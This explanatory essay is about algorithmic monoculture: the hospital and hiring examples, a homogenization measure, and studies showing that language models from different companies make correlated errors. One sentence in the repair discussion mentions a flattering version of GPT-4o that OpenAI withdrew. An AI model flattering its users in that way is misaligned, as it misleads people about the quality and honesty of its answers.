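Suppose 100 hospitals each use a system that fails on 1% of days. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, whether they all use separate systems or copies of the same one. If the systems are separate and fail independently, patients can nearly always go to another hospital. If they are copies that fail on the same days, all 100 fail together on three or four days a year. Each system is equally reliable in both cases, but health care as a whole is much less reliable in the second.

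*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect on individuals. For $k$ systems, they calculate

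$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}.$$

If the systems failed independently, we would expect $H$ to be 1. For example, suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly reject one applicant in 100,000. If they use the same system and apply the same criteria, all five wrongly reject one applicant in ten, and $H$ is 10,000.

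Different systems can fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown the difference.

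Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, classifiers built on CLIP failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on those photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the smaller dataset.

Using models from different companies provides only partial protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

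Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With random rankings, the figure would be about 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference isn't necessarily all error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who called it unlikely makes an error in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

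Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. If both use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the second-ranked applicant, whereas making its own ranking would give it an independent assessment of everyone left. They proved that, under certain conditions, hiring can be worse overall when both firms use an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Each firm would still do better by adopting it, whatever the other did. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would improve hiring overall even if both firms used it.

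The size of this loss is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That conclusion concerns the total quality of hiring, so it doesn't rule out serious harm to applicants whom every employer rejects.

The main argument for a shared system is that its developer can also repair it everywhere at once. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about a day, and Waymo can update its whole fleet. If 1,000 companies each had a different faulty system, they would have to find and fix 1,000 faults. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that sharing spreads the cost of building a good system and lets everyone benefit from improvements.

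But a quick repair doesn't undo earlier harm, and it depends on someone noticing the fault. Some shared systems also aren't under central control, such as Epic's first sepsis model, which some hospitals still use. Even in systems that are, an update can spread a new fault as quickly as a repair. Developers can reduce that risk by releasing updates in stages and keeping the previous version ready to restore.
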